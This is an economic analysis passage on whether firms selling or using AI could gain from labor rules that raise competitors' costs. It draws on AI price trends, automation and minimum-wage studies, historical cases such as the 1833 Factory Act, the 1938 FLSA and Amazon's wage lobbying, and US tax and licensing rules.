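Falling AI prices can move a company through this range quickly. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on an AI test has fallen 13-fold a year. They based the estimate, made for the research group Epoch AI, on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. In January 2025, a score of 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

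The decline is steepest soon after AI first reaches a given score, at 66% a quarter, and slows to 32% a quarter two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that AI companies can charge extra for a new ability until competitors catch up.

Suppose the AI-heavy company starts at the top of the range, with a cost of $40.40, of which $3 is labor and $37.40 is AI fees. If the fees fall 13-fold a year, the company's cost reaches $35 after about three weeks. The rule would therefore make AI the cheaper option only about three weeks sooner than falling fees alone would have.

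The delay is longer if AI fees make up less of the cost and the company's other expenses stay the same:

| AI fees within a cost of $40.40 | Weeks to reach $35 if fees fall 13-fold a year | Weeks if fees fall 32% a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| $37.40 | 3 | 5 |
| $20 | 6 | 11 |
| $10 | 16 | 26 |
| $6 | 47 | 78 |
| $5 | never | never |

In the last row, the cost would be $35.40 even if the AI were free. A rule on labor could therefore permanently determine which producer is cheaper, unless the company found savings elsewhere. In most of the other cases, a company that needed a year to get the rule adopted would have become the cheaper producer by then anyway.

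Test scores probably overstate how fast the cost of real work is falling. Roodman and Bye call them an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market. A reader of their article pointed out that the cost of finished work also includes failed attempts, software that checks the results and often a person who approves them. That cost should fall more slowly than the price of the AI. Insurance claims that need a person's approval would also become more expensive to process under the rule.

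A company may also want a better model instead of a cheaper one. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of a given level of performance falls more slowly, by a factor of five to ten a year, and finds that running the most advanced models has become more expensive. A claims processor that always needs the newest model might therefore stay in the range for much longer than the table suggests.

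The larger margin can outlast this range because it depends on who sets the price. It lasts as long as AI-heavy companies cannot serve everyone and customers still need human-staffed ones. Cheaper AI shortens that period too, because it helps new AI-heavy companies enter and push the price down.

### A company that sells AI

An AI developer sells to human-staffed companies, mixed companies and AI-heavy ones. It sells more if higher wages lead these customers to use more AI per claim, but less if higher prices lead the public to buy less insurance, because its customers then process fewer claims.

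The economists Alfred Marshall and John Hicks worked out which effect is larger. Their result applies to an industry that uses two inputs, here labor and AI. It assumes that competition makes the price of the final product follow its cost, that doubling both inputs doubles output, and that the price of AI stays the same. When wages rise by 1%, the industry's demand for AI then changes by this percentage:

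labor's share of cost × (σ − η).

The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how readily producers replace one input with another. If σ is 1.5, a 1% rise in wages relative to the price of AI increases the ratio of AI to labor by 1.5%. The elasticity of final demand, η (eta), measures how sensitive customers are to price. If η is 0.5, a 1% rise in the price of the final product reduces sales by 0.5%. Higher wages lead producers to use more AI relative to labor, but they also raise the price of the final product and reduce sales, so the developer gains only if σ is larger than η.

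The formula adds two effects. If labor makes up 60% of cost, a 1% wage increase raises the product's cost and price by 0.6%, so sales fall by 0.6 × η percent. Producers also replace some labor with AI, which raises AI use per unit of output by 0.6 × σ percent.

The developer might gain in bookkeeping, because software can do much of the work and businesses need accounts even if the price goes up. It might lose in private tutoring, because AI can help a tutor prepare lessons, but many parents want a person to teach their children and would buy fewer hours at a higher price. The table shows the effect of a 10% wage increase in both industries. The elasticities are invented, and labor makes up 60% of cost in each case.

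| Effect of a 10% wage increase | Bookkeeping (σ = 1.5, η = 0.5) | Tutoring (σ = 0.4, η = 1.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the service | +6% | +6% |
| Amount of the service sold | −3% | −7.2% |
| AI used per unit of service | +9% | +2.4% |
| Total AI purchases | +6% | −4.8% |
| Total employment | −9% | −8.8% |
| AI purchases per worker | +15% | +4% |

Workers lose about as many jobs in tutoring as in bookkeeping, but the developer benefits only in bookkeeping. A large loss of jobs after a wage increase therefore does not prove that AI developers gained from it.

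σ describes the whole industry and not just the choices within each company. If claims move from human-staffed companies to AI-heavy ones, the industry uses more AI and less labor even though no company has changed its methods. σ can therefore be high in an industry where individual companies rarely replace their staff.

A law can also push σ close to zero. If every AI-drafted medical report needs ten minutes of a doctor's time, hospitals cannot respond to higher pay for doctors by using more AI and fewer doctors. The reports become more expensive, hospitals order fewer of them, and the developer loses sales. With labor at 60% of cost and η at 0.5, a 10% rise in doctors' pay would reduce AI purchases by 3%. A developer that sells into such a market would want doctors' time to be cheap or the requirement removed.

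The effect shrinks as labor's share of cost falls. If AI took over most bookkeeping and labor's share fell from 60% to 10%, the same 10% wage increase would raise AI purchases by only 1%. Developers stand to gain the most from expensive labor while people still do most of the work, if AI is already a good substitute for them.

Even then, the gain may be small compared with the gain from technical progress. A rule that raises the cost of an hour of work from $30 to $36 makes labor 20% more expensive relative to AI. If AI prices fall 13-fold a year, the same change in relative price takes less than four weeks. At the slower rate of 32% a quarter, it takes about six weeks.

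The calculation also assumes that the developer can supply more AI at the same price. A developer short of computing power may instead respond to higher demand by raising its price. This would increase its profit but reduce what its customers save by replacing workers.

The value of σ for AI differs between tasks and changes as models improve, so no single estimate can settle the question. *The Price of Progress* suggests that better data on quality-adjusted AI prices could help economists estimate how readily businesses substitute AI for labor.

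### Does expensive labor speed up automation?

Evidence on older technology suggests that employers replace some workers when labor becomes more expensive. *People versus machines* (Lordan and Neumark, 2018) studied minimum wages in the United States from 1980 to 2015, focusing on workers with no more than a high school diploma. It scored their occupations by how routine the work was, giving high scores to jobs with repeated, predictable steps and little unpredictable physical work or abstract thinking. Machinists and typesetters scored high, while bus drivers scored low.

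Lordan and Neumark counted the most routine third of this work as automatable. They calculated the automatable share of each industry's low-skilled employment in the urban and nonurban parts of each state. They then tested whether that share fell when the state's minimum wage rose, controlling for lasting differences between areas and nationwide changes from year to year.

A 10% increase in the minimum wage reduced the share of low-skilled jobs that were automatable by about 1%, and by about 1.8% in manufacturing. These are proportional changes, so in an industry with the average share of 30%, the share would fall to about 29.7%. The effect is therefore modest, at least for increases of ordinary size.

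The study also followed individual workers and found that, after a minimum wage increase, low-skilled workers in automatable jobs were more likely to be out of work or in a worse job. The effects were larger for the youngest and oldest workers, for women and for Black workers. Some higher-skilled workers had better opportunities, perhaps because companies needed people to install and maintain the new machines.

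Employers seem to have responded fairly quickly, since Lordan and Neumark found no significant further effect from minimum wages in earlier years. However, their measure already averaged wages in a way that could capture responses over nearly two years. A delay that long would matter more today because AI prices can fall so far in the meantime.

Lordan and Neumark measured the loss of jobs that machines could do, but they did not observe purchases of machines, so their results do not show who profited. A factory that closed its typesetting department and bought nothing would look the same in their data as one that replaced its typesetters with software.

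Lordan and Neumark describe another minimum wage study, by Aaronson and Phelan, who followed low-wage workers from 1999 to 2009 and estimated whether they still had a job within two years. They found that minimum wage increases led to job losses in routine mental work, but found no such losses in routine manual work or in nonroutine work. This suggests that a developer whose software replaces clerks is more likely to gain from a higher minimum wage than one that hopes to replace people in varied work.

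A company can also replace workers by having its customers do the work unpaid. Basker and colleagues give self-service gas stations and ATMs as examples. Self-service can reduce paid labor even when the task is hard to automate. An insurer could similarly use a chatbot to lead customers through their own claims.

Laws that make it harder to dismiss workers provide another test, since employers who expect to pay for dismissals may hesitate to hire. Autor, Kerr and Kugler (2007), in *Does Employment Protection Reduce Productivity?*, compared American states as their courts adopted protections against wrongful dismissal. Manufacturing plants used more capital per worker after the protections took effect, which is consistent with replacing labor. But employment also grew strongly. That would not be expected if dismissal costs discouraged hiring, and Autor and colleagues call it a puzzle.

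Evidence from more countries is less favorable to software sellers. Cette, Lopez and Mairesse (2016), in *Labour Market Regulations and Capital Intensity*, examined changes in employment protection across 14 countries and 18 industries between 1988 and 2007. Stricter protection was associated with more buildings and ordinary machinery per worker and with less research and development, but it had no significant effect on computers, software and communications equipment. If AI resembles earlier information technology, strict dismissal laws might do little to increase its sales.

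Both studies of employment protection measure capital relative to labor, which is not enough to determine whether the sellers of machines gained. That ratio can rise while total sales fall. In the tutoring example, AI purchases per worker rise by 4%, but total AI purchases fall by 4.8%. A study testing whether developers profit from expensive labor would have to measure total spending on AI as well as spending per employee.

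All of this research also predates current AI, which can write programs and draft legal documents as well as do routine tasks. Programmers and lawyers usually earn far more than the minimum wage, so raising it would do little to make them more expensive. To do that, an AI developer would need a different rule, such as a payroll tax without an upper limit or a requirement that a second professional check each piece of human work.

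## Have firms used labor laws against their competitors before?

Firms have backed labor laws that cost their competitors more than themselves, and some have probably profited. It is much harder to show that they backed these laws in order to hurt competitors. Besides the Pennington coal case, the main evidence comes from English textile mills in the 1830s, American manufacturing in the 1930s and 1970s, and Amazon's support for a higher minimum wage.

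### How researchers test for it

One test is to compare how much a rule would cost each firm with whether the firm supports it. If firms are trying to burden their rivals, those that would pay little should support the rule and those that would pay a lot should oppose it. In the bookkeeping example, AI services would support the two-hour review and human bookkeepers would oppose it. But the same pattern would appear even if no firm were trying to burden its rivals. A company that already pays high wages can support a minimum wage to please its customers or because it thinks the policy is right, since the policy would cost it almost nothing.

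A second test uses share prices around key votes and court rulings. Researchers estimate how much a company's shares would have moved with the market that day and attribute the rest of the movement to the news. If the shares usually match the market but rise 2% on a day when the market rises 0.5%, the news was worth about 1.5% of the company's value. The method works only when the news surprises investors, and it leaves out companies without traded shares, which include most small rivals. It measures how much investors expect a company to gain from a rule, which doesn't show whether the company wanted it.

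Researchers can also measure which firms grew after the rule took effect. This comes closest to showing that firms gained from the rule, but large or modern firms often grow faster than their rivals anyway, so the study needs a comparison with places or industries the rule did not cover. Growth also doesn't establish motive, so historians need testimony, letters and business accounts as well. People who testify about a proposed law have reasons to be less than fully truthful.

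### The Factory Act of 1833

Britain's earlier factory laws had no effective means of enforcement. The *Factories Act 1833* provided for four inspectors, who could enter any textile mill at any hour while it was running. Mills could no longer employ children under nine. Children under 13 had to attend school and could work at most nine hours a day and 48 hours a week, a limit phased in over two and a half years. Workers under 18 could not work at night, or for more than 12 hours a day or 69 hours a week, but the law did not limit adults' hours.

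Most historians credited humanitarian campaigners and the labor movement with Britain's Factory Act of 1833, which limited children's working hours. The economist Howard Marvel, in *Factory Regulation* (1977), credited the leading textile manufacturers instead. According to the summary of his argument in Jane Takes on History's *Bootleggers, Baptists, and Child Labor* (2020), large mills generally ran on steam. Smaller mills on rivers relied more on children and often lost working time to droughts and floods, which they made up with long hours afterward. Limiting children's hours would therefore raise the small mills' costs and reduce their output, which would raise the price of all mills' cloth and yarn. The Reform Act of 1832 had just given manufacturers more seats in Parliament, which would explain why an effective law passed a year later.

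Marvel also cited the record of prosecutions as evidence. Once the inspectors started work, small mills received a disproportionate share of the penalties. He was not certain whether this was because the large mills had political influence or because the small ones committed more offenses.

The idea of inspectors also came from manufacturers who testified to the royal commission behind the Act, according to Mark Harbor's *Why was legislation to improve factory conditions enacted between 1833 and 1850*. This fits Marvel's theory, since an unenforced law does not raise a rival's costs. It fits equally well with the more innocent explanation that owners who intended to obey the law did not want to lose business to owners who ignored it.

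#### Did steam mills stand to gain?

Children made up a larger share of the workforce in water mills than in steam mills. *Child Labor and the Factory Acts* (Nardinelli 1980) found no reliable national totals, but estimated from district and factory reports that the share was 50% to 200% higher in 1835. The low end of that range is based on estimated shares of 21% in water mills and 14% in steam mills.

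These figures allow a rough version of the profit test. Suppose the Act added the same cost for each child, and both kinds of mill needed the same number of workers per pound of yarn. If children made up 14% of the steam mill's workers and 21% of the water mill's, the steam mill's extra cost per pound would be two-thirds of the water mill's. The steam mill would gain only if the price of yarn rose by more than two-thirds of the water mill's extra cost. If the water mill's share of children were three times the steam mill's, the top of Nardinelli's range, the price would need to rise by just over one-third of that cost.

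The price may not have risen that far. Robert Hyde Greg told the commission that when prices went up, sales fell by a larger proportion. Greg opposed shorter hours, so he had an interest in saying this, but British mills did export much of their output and had foreign competitors that the Act did not cover.

The Act also let water mills make up time lost because of too much or too little water. A mill could add three hours a week to the legal limits until it had recovered the lost time, as long as it did so within six months. At that rate, it would take 23 weeks to recover one lost week of 69 hours, and a mill that lost two weeks could recover only a little more than half of the time. The allowance was too small to remove the disadvantage, but lawmakers would probably not have included it if their only purpose had been to burden water mills.

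Carolyn Tuttle, an economic historian, finds it fairly convincing that small fines and lax enforcement made the Act a weak deterrent compared with what a child's work was worth. That would have reduced the Act's cost to water mills and any benefit to their rivals.

#### Which mill owners took which side?

Individual owners' positions do not match Marvel's division very well. In *Accounting and social conflict*, Toms and Shepherd (2017) compared what owners told Parliament with their businesses' surviving accounts. Greg fits the theory, since his Quarry Bank Mill ran on water, relied heavily on child labor and opposed regulation. But Holland Hoole, another prominent opponent, ran a steam-powered mill in Manchester. William Kenworthy, who also used steam, published calculations in favor of shorter hours in 1842. Steam owners were therefore on both sides, though Hoole and Kenworthy were arguing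 about different bills a decade apart.

The accounts show why researchers should be careful with firms' own claims about what a regulation would cost them. Greg testified that the alternative before Parliament in 1833, a bill for a ten-hour day, would add 0.55 pence to the cost of a pound of yarn, which he called "equal to a good profit". His figures came from a single mill in an unusually poor year. They included charges for wear and obsolescence that did not appear in the mill's books, and they left out his family's more profitable mills at Bury and Lancaster. Edward Tufnell, one of the commissioners, then used the accounts of an unnamed business to argue against the ten-hour day. Toms and Shepherd matched those accounts to Quarry Bank's private ledgers.

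Greg's evidence helped defeat the ten-hour bill, and the narrower Act on children passed instead. Manufacturers may also have accepted the Act for a reason unrelated to their competitors. A ten-hour limit on everyone under 18 would in practice have shortened the adults' day too, because adults could not run the machines without their young assistants. Under the Act, a mill could use two sets of children in turn and keep the adults working.

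#### Workers and landowners

Some contemporaries thought adult workers were the ones using the law against a competitor. The economist Nassau Senior argued in 1837 that the spinners had failed to win a ten-hour day through their unions and had then used the plight of children to try to get it from Parliament. *Senior vs. Polanyi on the Motivations Behind the 1833 Factory Act* (Özgür, 2012) contrasts this with Karl Polanyi's view that workers had little influence and that landowners backed factory laws to resist the mill owners, who wanted cheaper food.

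Harbor quotes direct evidence for Senior's view, a resolution from a public meeting in Leeds in 1831 which said that a restrictive law would help by "calling into employment many adult males". But the workers' short-time committees did not get the law they wanted. They boycotted the royal commission, and the ten-hour movement objected to the use of two sets of children, which could keep adults at work for 16 hours a day. Özgür also examined four books from the dozen years after the Act. Andrew Ure and William Cooke Taylor, who both defended child labor, blamed the unions, while Peter Gaskell and Friedrich Engels pointed to the terrible conditions in the mills. All four were taking part in the political argument, so their agreement with a theory is weak evidence for it.

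#### Was child labor already disappearing?

If mills were giving up child labor anyway, the law cost them less and had less effect on competition. *Child Labor and the Division of Labor in the Early English Cotton Mills* (Galbi 1997) found that the share of young workers had been falling long before the 1833 Act. In Stockport, workers under 18 made up 58% of the cotton workforce in the surveys of 1816–19 and 36% in 1835, before the Act had taken full effect. Their share fell from 65% to 47% in Preston and from 47% to 39% in Manchester. Galbi argues that the first mills hired children because adults without factory experience were unproductive, and that later mills could hire experienced adults who had worked in the mills as children.

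Nardinelli likewise thought that technology and rising incomes were reducing child labor, and that the Act sped up the decline. Factory inspectors' figures show that once enforcement began, the number of children under 13 in textile mills fell from 56,000 in 1835 to 33,000 in 1838, and their share of the workforce halved from 15.9% to 7.9%.

*Child labour and industrialization* (You and Tertzakian, 2025) casts doubt on whether the fall in child labour was real. It compares the names of children in the records of two large cotton firms, Quarry Bank and the Strutt mills in Derbyshire, with the 1851 census, and finds that the census missed about a third of those at work. Correcting only the cotton figures gives 58,000 children under 13 in textiles in 1851, slightly more than the inspectors counted in 1835. At the Strutt mills, children's share of the workforce rose from 17.9% in 1838 to 22%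 in 1841, then fell to 11.5% by 1844.

Textile employment was growing, so a stable number of children could still be a shrinking share, and two large firms may not be typical. But if You and Tertzakian are right, the firms that coped best with the Act were those large enough to set up schools and organize children into shifts, rather than those that had stopped using children. Quarry Bank was one of these large firms, although its owner had been among the most outspoken opponents of regulation. A mill's size may then have mattered more than whether it ran on water or steam.

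Marvel's claim about the Act's costs has held up better than his claim about its purpose. The Act probably did burden small water mills more than large steam mills, but nobody has shown that steam mills earned more because of it. Their later growth does not prove that they did, because *The Industrial Revolution*, an older economic history, describes small mills and water mills as already dying out. The owners' divided positions and the allowance for lost water time are both evidence against steam mills having planned to ruin their rivals, though some manufacturers may still have welcomed the harm to rivals.

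### The Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938

A conflict between North and South lay behind the first lasting federal minimum wage in the United States. Southern wages were well below northern ones, and northern textile towns had been losing mills to the South for years. The Fair Labor Standards Act set a minimum of 25 cents an hour, with increases to 40 cents by 1945. If a southern mill paid 20 cents an hour and a northern mill paid 40, the first minimum would raise the southern mill's hourly labor cost by 25% and leave the northern mill's unchanged. Any resulting rise in the price of cloth would be extra profit for the northern mill.

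Congress openly stated its interest in competition in the Fair Labor Standards Act, whose opening findings describe poor labor conditions as "an unfair method of competition in commerce". In 1941, the Supreme Court upheld the law against a Georgia lumber producer in *United States v. Darby* and accepted preventing such competition as a legitimate purpose. But someone who cared only about workers would also want to stop employers from competing through very low pay, since good employers might otherwise have to cut wages to survive.

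The industry wage codes of the early New Deal had allowed lower minimums in the South. The 1938 Act let committees recommend higher rates for particular industries before 1945, but it prohibited rates set solely by region, so the South did not automatically get a lower minimum. The committees still had to consider differences in transportation, living and production costs, which gave southern employers grounds to argue for lower rates. This requirement, like the allowance for water mills, looks like a compromise with the producers whom the law would hurt most.

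Andrew Seltzer tested the regional explanation in *The Political Economy of the Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938* (1995) by relating votes in Congress to the economic interests of members' states and districts. Local interests help explain the votes, as the theory of raising rivals' costs predicts. His method applies the exposure test to legislators instead of firms. It has the extra weakness that a northern senator might have voted for the bill to please mill owners, union members or voters who disliked child labor, and all three groups were more common in the same states.

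The National Association of Manufacturers opposed the law even though it had many northern members. Unions had reason to support a minimum wage because low-paid southern workers competed with their members for jobs. Southern politicians also had reasons to resist it that had little to do with textile prices, including many white employers' wish to keep Black workers' pay low. The law may therefore have raised southern firms' costs mainly at the request of northern labor, with northern employers also benefiting.

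### Workplace safety and environmental rules

In *Predation through Regulation* (1987), Ann Bartel and Lacy Glenn Thomas looked for the profits directly. They studied two agencies created in 1970, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). They counted both a firm's own cost of obeying a rule and the rule's indirect effect, meaning what the firm gains or loses because its competitors must obey it too.

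Bartel and Thomas described two ways the indirect effect can arise. Under a compliance asymmetry, inspectors treat all firms alike, but some firms, often the smaller ones, find the rule more expensive to meet. Under an enforcement asymmetry, inspectors are stricter with some firms than with others. In the prosecutions Marvel studied, small mills may have suffered more either because compliance was harder for them or because inspectors pursued them more often.

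The 1987 paper "Predation through Regulation" used data on American manufacturing industries in the 1970s to estimate how workplace safety and environmental rules affected wages and profits, allowing for differences in firm size, unionization and location. It concluded that the rules had shifted income from small, nonunion firms in the southern "Sun Belt" to large, unionized firms in the northern "Frost Belt". Workers at the larger firms also gained, through higher wages, which gave unions and employers a common interest in strict rules.

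The 1970s are a difficult decade for such a study because oil prices jumped twice, there was a deep recession, and industry was moving south. A statistical model can allow for some of this, but industry averages cannot show whether a particular large firm gained at the expense of a particular small one. The result also doesn't show that anyone intended the effects it measures, despite the word "predation" in the title. Environmental law, for example, was usually stricter for new plants than for existing ones. That favored the older industrial North, but lawmakers could have chosen it simply because refitting an old plant is expensive.

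Two studies of share prices disagree about whether textile companies gained or lost from OSHA's limit on cotton dust. The agency limited the dust in mills because it causes a lung disease, and removing it required costly equipment. Michael Maloney and Robert McCormick reported in *A Positive Theory of Environmental Quality Regulation* (1982) that textile companies' shares had done unusually well around announcements about the rule, as if investors expected higher cloth prices to more than cover the cost. John Hughes, Wesley Magat and William Ricks reexamined the question in 1986 and found losses instead. Results like these can depend on which companies and dates a researcher chooses, since a rule takes years to write and investors don't learn of it on a single day.

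The textile industry's trade association fought the cotton dust rule to the Supreme Court and lost in 1981. If textile firms' shares did gain, the association spent years resisting a rule that benefited many of its members. Either managers or investors misjudged the rule's effects, or the association was speaking for the mills that stood to lose.

### Amazon and the federal minimum wage

In October 2018, Amazon announced it would pay all its US employees at least $15 an hour from November 1. It also said it would lobby to raise the federal minimum wage, which was $7.25. In a letter to shareholders the following April, its chief executive, Jeff Bezos, challenged the company's top retail competitors to match its pay. Amazon later supported a bill to raise the federal minimum to $15, but Congress did not pass it.

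Amazon's situation closely matches the theory. Walmart's starting wage in late 2018 was $11 an hour, while Amazon already paid at least $15. A $15 minimum that took effect at once would have raised Walmart's cost for a new employee by $4 an hour without raising Amazon's costs. But the bills before Congress would have raised the minimum over several years, and by the time it reached $15, competitors might have been paying that much anyway.

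There are other explanations for Amazon's position. Unemployment was at its lowest in almost half a century, and the company needed a large number of workers before Christmas. It was also under political attack. A month earlier, Senator Bernie Sanders had introduced the Stop BEZOS Act, which would have taxed large employers whose workers relied on public benefits. These pressures explain the raise better than they explain the lobbying, since Amazon could have raised its own pay without saying anything about other employers' pay. But once it had paid for the raise, Amazon could improve its reputation at little extra cost by publicly supporting a higher minimum wage.

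A higher federal minimum wage could have hurt Amazon as an employer. Its $15 wage helped it attract and keep staff while other warehouses and shops paid $11. If the law had forced them all to pay $15, Amazon would have lost that advantage and might have had to raise its pay again. It would have gained overall only if higher prices at competing retailers brought it more profit than the tighter competition for workers cost it.

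Large employers' voluntary pay raises have pushed up competitors' wages even without a new law. *Spillover Effects from Voluntary Employer Minimum Wages* (Derenoncourt, Noelke and colleagues, 2021) used millions of online job advertisements to compare local areas before and after Amazon and other large employers raised their minimum pay. When Amazon's advertised wages rose by 10%, other employers in the same area raised theirs by an average of 2.3%. At that rate, a 25% raise at Amazon would raise nearby employers' advertised wages by almost 6%.

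This shows that one company's decision can raise its rivals' labor costs, though Amazon had to raise its own costs much more. A higher federal minimum wage would have raised rivals' costs more than Amazon's, so Amazon's lobbying is better evidence for the strategy than its pay raise. But the study measured wages and employment, so it cannot show whether Amazon took sales from the employers that had to pay more.

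## Do today's rules cost more for people or for AI?

US taxes make human work somewhat more expensive relative to AI, but rules that reserve work for people can keep AI out of a job however cheap it is. The balance differs by occupation. An employer pays payroll tax on a bookkeeper's wages but not on an AI service, and no law requires a person to keep the books. An Illinois employer pays the same tax on a therapist's wages, but state law prohibits AI from providing therapy.

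### The tax on one job

Suppose an accounting firm pays a bookkeeper $60,000 a year and could buy an AI service that does the same work for the same price. According to the IRS's *Topic no. 751, Social Security and Medicare withholding rates*, employer and employee each pay 6.2% of the salary for Social Security, on earnings up to $184,500 in 2026, and 1.45% for Medicare. The firm therefore owes $4,590 in payroll tax if it employs the bookkeeper and none if it buys the AI service. It can deduct the salary, payroll tax or AI fee from its taxable profit in the year it pays them.

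| | Bookkeeper | AI service |
|---|---|---|
| Salary or fee | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Employer's payroll tax | $4,590 | $0 |
| Cost before income tax | $64,590 | $60,000 |
| Corporate tax saved by the deduction (21%) | $13,564 | $12,600 |
| Cost after tax | $51,026 | $47,400 |

The firm would pay up to $64,590 for the AI service before it preferred the bookkeeper. Employers also pay for unemployment insurance, which widens the gap. But some states charge sales tax on software subscriptions, and a 6% tax would add $3,600 to the AI fee and close most of the gap.

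The payroll tax adds a smaller percentage to high salaries because the Social Security part applies only to the first $184,500. It adds 7.65% to the bookkeeper's salary but 5.3% to that of a lawyer who earns $300,000.

All of this assumes that the bookkeeper would still earn $60,000 without the tax. Michel points out in *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*, also published by the libertarian Cato Institute (2026), that economists generally expect workers to bear most of the employer's payroll tax through lower pay. On that view, the firm would pay a salary of about $64,590 without the tax, so the tax lowers the bookkeeper's pay but gives the firm no extra reason to choose AI. The argument is weakest for minimum-wage workers, because employers cannot legally cut their pay to offset the tax. At the federal minimum of $7.25 an hour, the tax adds about 55 cents an hour to the employer's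 cost.

### How large is the tax gap?

The best-known estimate of the gap comes from *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, 2020), which puts the effective tax on labor at 25.5%. This rate combines the employer and employee shares of the payroll tax, an average income tax of about 10%, and an allowance for benefits such as health insurance, which workers value at roughly 65 cents for each dollar spent. Including the public benefits that people lose when they take a job raises the rate to 33.5%.

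Acemoglu and colleagues calculated the combined tax rate that companies, shareholders and lenders pay on the return from investing in equipment and software, after deductions. It fell from about 20% in 2000 to 10% in the 2010s and 5% after the 2017 tax reform. About half of the decline came from rules that let businesses deduct the cost of equipment sooner.

The most generous of these rules is full expensing, which lets a business deduct the whole cost in the year of purchase. The 2017 reform allowed it until 2022 and then phased it out, so that by 2025 a business could deduct only 40% immediately. A new tax law restored full expensing that year and made it permanent. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Marginal Effective Tax Rates* (2025), the law cut the effective rate on a corporation's new investment from 20.2% to 1.8% for prepackaged software and from 10.8% to 3.3% for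 equipment. For research and development, the rate fell from −28.5% to −47.2%, where a negative rate is a subsidy. AI developers, which spend heavily on research, may therefore have gained more from the law than the businesses that buy AI from them. The two sets of estimates use different methods and can't be compared directly, but both put today's tax on new software close to zero.

#### Is full expensing a bias toward machines?

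Wamhoff, Hughes and Frankel (2026), in *How Federal Tax Policy Can Address AI*, think today's tax rules favor machines over workers. They compare a business that pays $500,000 over ten years for a machine with one that pays a worker the same amount over the same period. The first can deduct the whole $500,000 in the first year, while the second has to spread its deductions over ten. Muresianu disagrees in *When Taxing AI, Don't Reinvent the Wheel*, written for the Tax Foundation, arguing that businesses have always deducted wages as they pay them, so letting them deduct a machine's full cost in the first year only puts machines on the same terms.

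Muresianu is right about a business that pays cash, because it deducts the machine's cost when it pays, just as it does with wages. A business that borrows does better, because it deducts the machine's full price at once and also deducts the interest as it pays it. Suppose it borrows at 5% and repays $50,000 at the end of each year for ten years. The $500,000 in payments covers a machine that costs about $386,000 and about $114,000 of interest. At a tax rate of 21%, the deductions are worth about $101,000 in today's money, roughly $20,000 more than the deductions for paying a worker $50,000 a year over the same period.

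The Congressional Research Service's figures show the same pattern. The 1.8% rate on software is a weighted average of 7.8% on investments funded by shareholders and −23.3% on those funded by corporate borrowing.

#### What the rates mean for costs

The difference in cost is smaller than the tax rates of 25.5% on labor and 5% on software suggest, because the labor tax applies to a worker's whole pay, whereas the software tax applies only to the return left after the software's loss of value. Suppose software costs $100,000, loses 23.4% of its value in a year (the average that Acemoglu and colleagues use) and must earn its owner $5,000 after tax. A year's use costs about $28,660 with a 5% tax on the return and about $30,070 with a 25% tax, which is only 5% more. Similarly, the Congressional Research Service estimates that the expensing rules of 2025 cut the cost of using business capital by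 2.3%, enough to raise investment by about 1.4%. AI fees would fall by 2.3% in a few days at the 13-fold annual decline that Roodman and Bye estimate.

Michel also doubts that capital is undertaxed. The top federal rate is 40.8% on wages and roughly 40% on corporate profits, including shareholders' taxes, and he cites average rates on investment of about 25% to 35%. These averages include the tax on unusually high profits, and that tax matters a great deal to an AI developer that earns such profits. The averages matter less to an insurer deciding whether to automate one more task that would barely pay for itself, because that decision depends on the tax on that particular investment, which is now very low.

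Acemoglu and colleagues are most concerned about tasks like these, where automation saves hardly any money but still displaces workers. In their model, the best tax rates would be about 18% on labor and 27% on capital. Compared with the taxes of the 2010s, these rates would reduce the range of automated tasks by 4.1% and raise employment by 4%, but the welfare gain would be equivalent to only a 0.38% increase in consumption. The model relies on uncertain estimates of how people respond to taxes, and it predates today's AI.

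### Other costs of employing people

Minimum wages affect few of the office jobs that AI can now do, because most of these already pay more. Overtime rules affect more of them. Federal law requires employers to pay most hourly workers time and a half after 40 hours a week, so someone on $20 an hour costs $1,100 for a 50-hour week instead of $1,000. The law adds no such premium to the price of an AI service. The employer can avoid the extra $100 by giving the last ten hours to someone else, but then it has to recruit and train that person.

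Employers also have to insure workers against injury, keep the workplace safe and handle complaints of discrimination. Some duties apply only to employers above a certain size. A business with 50 or more full-time workers, for instance, must offer them health insurance or risk a penalty. If it used AI to go from 52 full-time workers to 49, it would save three salaries and no longer have to offer the remaining workers insurance.

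The tax treatment of retraining is also disputed. The Mercatus Center, a research group that favors free markets, argues that a business can deduct an AI server immediately but faces complicated restrictions on deducting the cost of retraining the people who will use it. The Congressional Research Service, however, lists firm-specific training as immediately deductible, so the restrictions presumably matter most for general education and training for new careers.

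About a fifth of US workers hold an occupational license, and the years of study, exams and fees make their labor more expensive. This helps AI compete where the law lets anyone do the task, as it helps tax software compete with accountants, but licensing keeps AI out of tasks that the law reserves for license holders.

### Rules that require a human

Rules that restrict AI differ greatly in what they cost an AI business, depending mainly on how much human time they require.

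| Rule | What AI may still do | Main cost to an AI business |
|---|---|---|
| A safety operator in every vehicle | Drive, with a person on board | A full wage for each vehicle |
| A professional title reserved for people | The same tasks under another name | New wording |
| A ban on AI therapy | Office work for a licensed therapist | The whole market, unless it hires therapists |
| Human review of decisions | Make a recommendation | Some staff time for each decision |

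Requiring a safety operator can cancel out all of the savings from automation. Suppose a truck driver costs $30 an hour and a driving system costs $10. If the law requires a person on board who also earns $30, the automated truck costs $40 an hour, while the ordinary one still costs $30. By contrast, a 15-minute review of a dismissal might cost an employer $10.

In August 2025, Illinois banned AI from conducting therapy with clients or making treatment decisions, though licensed therapists may still use it for tasks such as scheduling and notes. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000. For legal advice, most states rely on older laws that bar anyone but a lawyer from advising people on their own cases. In February 2025, the Federal Trade Commission finalized an order under consumer law that required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 for advertising a "robot lawyer" without testing whether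 it performed as well as a human lawyer.

None of these rules stops a professional from using AI, so some deployers can profit from them. Suppose a lawyer charges $300 for a contract that takes three hours, and AI cuts the work to one hour. A company without lawyers might sell a similar contract for $20, but the law bars it from doing so. The lawyer can keep charging close to $300 and keep most of the savings, at least until other lawyers use AI to undercut the price. A law firm that has automated most of its work may therefore have good reason to defend a rule that requires a human.

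### Campaigns by unions and professions

Unions have openly campaigned for such rules. The AFL-CIO, a federation of 63 unions, started a task force in July 2025 to help state legislators write laws on AI at work. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Labor unions mobilize to challenge advance of algorithms in workplaces* describes several of the campaigns under way that summer:

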